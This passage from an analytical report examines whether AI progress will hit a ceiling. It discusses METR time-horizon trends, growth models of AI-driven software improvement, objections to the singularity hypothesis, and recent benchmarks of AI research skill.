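When ability improves steadily, the horizon grows quickly where f is flat and slowly where f is steep. If f became twice as steep for tasks longer than a week, the horizon's doubling time would go from four months to eight, even if the systems kept improving at the same rate. The tasks in METR's old set extend only to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for longer ones.

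Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the plotted values have grown exponentially.

Steady progress in ability also produces different curves depending on what is plotted. Ability itself rises in a straight line, and the horizon grows exponentially wherever f is linear. For tasks of one fixed length, the chance of success follows a logistic S-curve toward 100%, because the logarithm of the odds rises at a constant rate. We therefore can't tell from a curve's shape alone whether AI progress is about to stop.

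### What a bend would mean for a threshold

The horizon is relevant to a threshold singularity only if the threshold is stated in hours. Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Those doublings would take about 16 months at a doubling time of 131 days, or about two years at the old pace of 196 days. A return to the old pace would be an obvious bend on METR's plot, and it would delay this threshold by about eight months.

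If time horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of ten working months, they reach one working month about three weeks later than on the exponential trend, but if the ceiling is 100 hours, they never reach it. A slowdown at 20 or 30 hours would fit either ceiling until the curve had flattened much further, and METR's old tasks also give their least reliable measurements in that range. The slowdown would be evidence of a ceiling on ability only if it also appeared on longer tasks and in the underlying success rates.

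An AI that could do a month of software work would still be far from outdoing people at all mental work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR says its human completion times resemble those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The systems it tested also did much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

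The November update tested judgement directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so horizons on checkable tasks could keep doubling while progress on tasks that need judgement is slower.

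*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique, argues that this is already happening. It cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, which show far shorter horizons than benchmarks suggest. At a success rate of 80%, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's trend predict.

The second finding matters more for dates than the first. If horizons on real work were always a tenth of those on the benchmark, they would reach any given level 3.3 doublings later, a delay of about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. If they also grow more slowly, the delay is longer for higher levels. The record covers only four months, and staff give an AI different work as it improves, so the slower growth may partly reflect harder assignments. But horizons on real work could keep falling further behind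 even if METR's trend line stayed straight.

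## What would set the ceiling for AI

Curves fitted to past data don't establish how high AI's ceiling is, so an argument for a high or low ceiling has to start from what causes progress. AI is increasingly one of those causes, because it helps people build its successors. This feedback could bring AI to its ceiling quickly, or it could fade long before AI gets there.

### The loop in which AI improves AI

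Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. AI can improve its own software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. Most of the debate concerns software, because that loop could run on existing chips.

The model of ideas used earlier for world output describes this loop with one addition. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work, and let L be research effort:

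A′/A = cL^λ/A^φ

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort L grows steadily, software efficiency A settles into a steady growth rate at which the added effort offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling of effort then yields λ/φ doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns parameter, ρ. If ρ is 2, doubling the effort eventually makes the software four times as efficient.

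Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−φ). Progress speeds up if ρ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table assumes λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns (ρ) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in all |
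|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 2 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 1,023 years |

Without a ceiling, the first two rows are hyperbolas that reach infinity. With ρ at 2 and a logistic brake that caps efficiency at 1,000 times its starting level, progress accelerates only until A reaches a third of the ceiling. At that point, A doubles in little more than a month, and growth slows afterward. The brake has by then in effect reduced ρ to 1, because further gains get harder to find near a ceiling.

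Ord suggests in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a system's growing size or complexity might stall its improvement well before it approaches the best possible design.

### Estimates of the returns

ρ is hard to estimate because nobody agrees on what counts as research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 9.5 doublings of efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that over those years the number of researchers grew thirtyfold and the computing power used for experiments grew 3,000-fold. Then ρ would be about 1.9 if effort means researchers and about 0.8 if it means computing power. Automating research would multiply the researchers without multiplying the chips, so whether the loop speeds up can depend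 on which definition is right.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from evidence on AI algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also thought researchers might find ways around two obstacles: the months it takes to train a new system and the large amount of computing power that many experiments need.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious result. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI systems, and estimate how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that each point must raise it by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this measure the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining,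 although the estimate has been rising. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it is only indirect evidence about research.

Elaborate models can make such estimates look firmer than they are. A critic of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* accepted that the model was simple, but objected that a forty-page paper with a simulation of thousands of cases underplayed how crude its inputs were. Better measurements would help only to a limited extent. Ord points out that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, since returns may differ at higher levels. Locating a ceiling from the early part of a curve is difficult for the same reason.

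### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could become many times more intelligent than the cleverest person within a few years or months. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its supporters have not supplied it.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that researchers find the easy ideas first. The standard example is computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research. Even this decline is compatible with an explosion. A doubling every two years gives 21.5 doublings over the period, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is only 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ρ of about 5, far above the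 level needed for acceleration.

The figure of 5 does not carry over to AI software, because chip progress also needed factories and equipment, which extra AI researchers would not provide by themselves. But the example shows that diminishing returns are not enough to stop a feedback loop. Commenters on Harris's summary made the same point with growth models in which output goes to infinity despite strongly diminishing returns. A defender of the paper replied that it presents diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt that supporters have to overcome, not as decisive. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but the dispute still depends on the size of ρ.

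Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but computers clearly did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Whether AI research will accelerate depends on how much more research a better system gets done, which neither chess scale measures.

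The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would go at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and several uses of computing power as possible bottlenecks. How much each one would slow research depends on whether other inputs can replace it. Some of Harris's commenters expect that they often can. Developers who run short of data, for example, could design algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more.

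### The case for a smaller explosion

Other defenders answer Thorstad with a weaker claim. One commenter would use the word "singularity" if the world economy grew more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26% a year. A critic in the same discussion insisted on distinguishing such a jump to faster growth from growth that keeps accelerating. In this report's terms, the jump is a growth-mode singularity if it lasts, and it does not require a runaway loop.

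Even a fading loop could produce a large burst of progress. Suppose ρ is only 0.5, as in the last row of the table, but AI raises research effort a hundredfold on the day it takes over the research. Progress then starts at a hundred times its old pace and slows steadily. By the end of the first year, the growth rate has returned to its old level, but the software has become about a hundred times as efficient.

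The example assumes that a hundred times as many AI researchers do a hundred times as much research. Critics object that copies of one system share the same blind spots, whereas people bring different training and ideas, and science often advances through their disagreements. Defenders answer that copies can work on separate problems and learn different things. A company that keeps hiring people also has to settle for less talented ones, which does not happen with copies. Neither side has measured how much shared blind spots would slow research. If they slow it a lot, or if experiments compete for the same chips, the burst will be much smaller.

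### Why the limit need not be near the human level

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepted that intelligence may have limits but saw little reason to expect them close to the human level. Human brains had to be small enough to be born and had to run on the energy people could get from food, and evolution did not shape them for doing science. It would be a strange coincidence if they were near the maximum intelligence that physics allows.

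A commenter on Harris's summary takes this further and suggests that humans are close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. On this view, our ability to do science is a lucky by-product of skills that evolved for using tools and dealing with other people.

These arguments make a high ceiling plausible, but they don't show that AI will reach it. To show that, Chalmers relies on a separate claim, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who had only somewhat more design ability than the average person yet designed the computer. Thorstad objects that such an example supports the claim at one level of intelligence, while an intelligence explosion requires it to hold at every higher level too. Some of Turing's contemporaries were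 also probably more intelligent than he was, and they did not design the first computer.

The claims that AI has a high ceiling and high returns therefore need separate evidence. If ρ were 0.5 and AI got no initial burst, a ceiling a thousand times above the present level would be irrelevant for centuries.

### What AI can already do in AI research

The best recent evidence concerns one part of the loop, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task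 was the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same scores with less than half the computing time. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores did not speed up in the same way, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months throughout the period. Both trends can be right because a score usually rises more slowly the longer an attempt runs. If it rises with the fifth root of computing time, for example, a researcher whose scores are 15% better needs only half the time to match a rival. Fast growth in efficiency may therefore come with much slower growth in what the research achieves.

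Jaffe and Sherburn also fitted an S-curve whose limit they had estimated independently. They asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. Some error is unavoidable because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score, so they ran 24 of the experiments nine times each to measure it. The unavoidable error was at least 0.21 on their scale, compared with 0.61 for guessing that the last score would repeat. The best models had closed about half of this gap, and on the fitted curve they would close 90% of it by October 2030. This forecast is more informative than most S-curve forecasts because its limit comes from measured noise rather than from the bend of the curve.

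The models were weaker in other respects. In the strongest human attempts, people checked how much results varied by chance and ignored smaller improvements, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. Most of the human submissions also combined known methods, and none of the experts' work was classed as invented either. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, note that AI has been solving extremely hard open problems in mathematics, so these eight tasks can't show that AI is incapable of new ideas.

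Choosing which problems to work on is a different skill, and the evidence there is less favourable to AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. In political science, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to ask better questions.

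If choosing problems stays a human job, it could become the slow tenth of the work. Jaffe and Sherburn assume this won't happen in the projections they derive from their results. They put their measured trend into the AI Futures Model, in which better research judgement alone can set off an explosion. The share of simulations with such an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These projections assume that the skills they did not measure improve as fast as those they did, and they call the results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

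They also added their result to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose 9% estimate left out better experiments. If research is fully automated, the loop then sustains itself over most of the plausible range for the value of researcher quality. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

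### The proposed ceilings compared

An S-curve rules out a threshold singularity only if its ceiling lies below the threshold. In the table, the threshold is machines that are better than people at research as a whole, including choosing problems.

| What sets the limit | Where the ceiling lies relative to the threshold |
|---|---|
| Physics of computation | Far above |
| Lack of demand for computing power | At most far above, with no lower figure given |
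| Best possible software | Above, by an unknown amount |
| Today's kind of neural network | Unknown |
| Chips and energy | Probably above, but they limit the number of AI researchers |
| Training data | Possibly below for work that is hard to check |
| Time for experiments | Limits the speed of progress rather than its level |

Of the possible ceilings, physical limits leave the most room for growth. Kurzweil estimates that a one-kilogram computer could potentially perform 10⁴² calculations per second, which is 26 orders of magnitude above the 10¹⁶ he allows for a human brain. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not reliably predict chaotic systems. But people face those limits too, so they would not stop a machine from outdoing people.

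The ceiling that Modis expects from falling demand is much lower. He puts it at least 25 orders of magnitude below the ultimate 10⁵⁰ operations per second that he attributes to Kurzweil, or at most 10²⁵. If this is what $1,000 can buy, it falls just short of the 10²⁶ that Kurzweil requires for 2045, so Kurzweil's singularity never comes. Yet 10²⁵ would match the computing power of a billion human brains by Kurzweil's estimate, so a ceiling that rules out his singularity could still be far above the level of one brain. Modis also rejects calculating speed as a measure of intelligence, so he would not accept that this much computing power amounts to a billion minds.

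Chips are already cheap enough for the research threshold if the software is good enough. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so ten match Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ for a brain. Ten cost $25 an hour at Jaffe and Sherburn's figure of $2.50 per chip, compared with $119 for an expert. One of Harris's commenters assumed a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure, which would reduce the cost to 25 cents an hour. Energy does not change this conclusion much. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and if cooling and other equipment double that, a one-gigawatt data centre could power some 70,000 brain equivalents even on Kurzweil's higher estimate.

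Limited supplies of chips and energy could slow machines' approach to the threshold, or hold back progress after they pass it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better algorithms have so far depended on ever more computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital may slow the growth of computing power.

The human brain also gives a lower bound for the best possible software. It learns to do research on about 20 watts, so some way of processing information reaches the threshold with very modest resources. This doesn't show that neural networks trained by today's methods can do the same. Ord warns that even the best network might fall far short of what the same computing power could achieve, and that progress might stall even earlier because of flaws in the systems that start the loop. Models have already outperformed experts at designing experiments on small tasks that can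 be scored quickly, so any ceiling on that skill is above the human level, but there is no such evidence for choosing problems.

Data could impose the lowest ceiling. Written records leave out much of what people know, especially skills they can't put into words and the background to particular decisions. Recent training also relies heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider whether AI might get rapidly better at narrow problems, such as making training more efficient, without improving much at broader work. In their model, software efficiency can keep accelerating after capability has reached a hard ceiling, so an explosion in efficiency would not show that the systems were still becoming more capable.

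Time differs from the other limits because a minimum time per round of improvement would rule out infinite growth at a finite date but would not keep AI below the threshold. Ord estimates that a round can take decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better training method, and seconds for changes to the software tools around a model. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so their gains would soon run out unless the slower ones kept up. Even with a minimum time per round, growth could keep accelerating if each round multiplied capability by more than the last. If automation made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.
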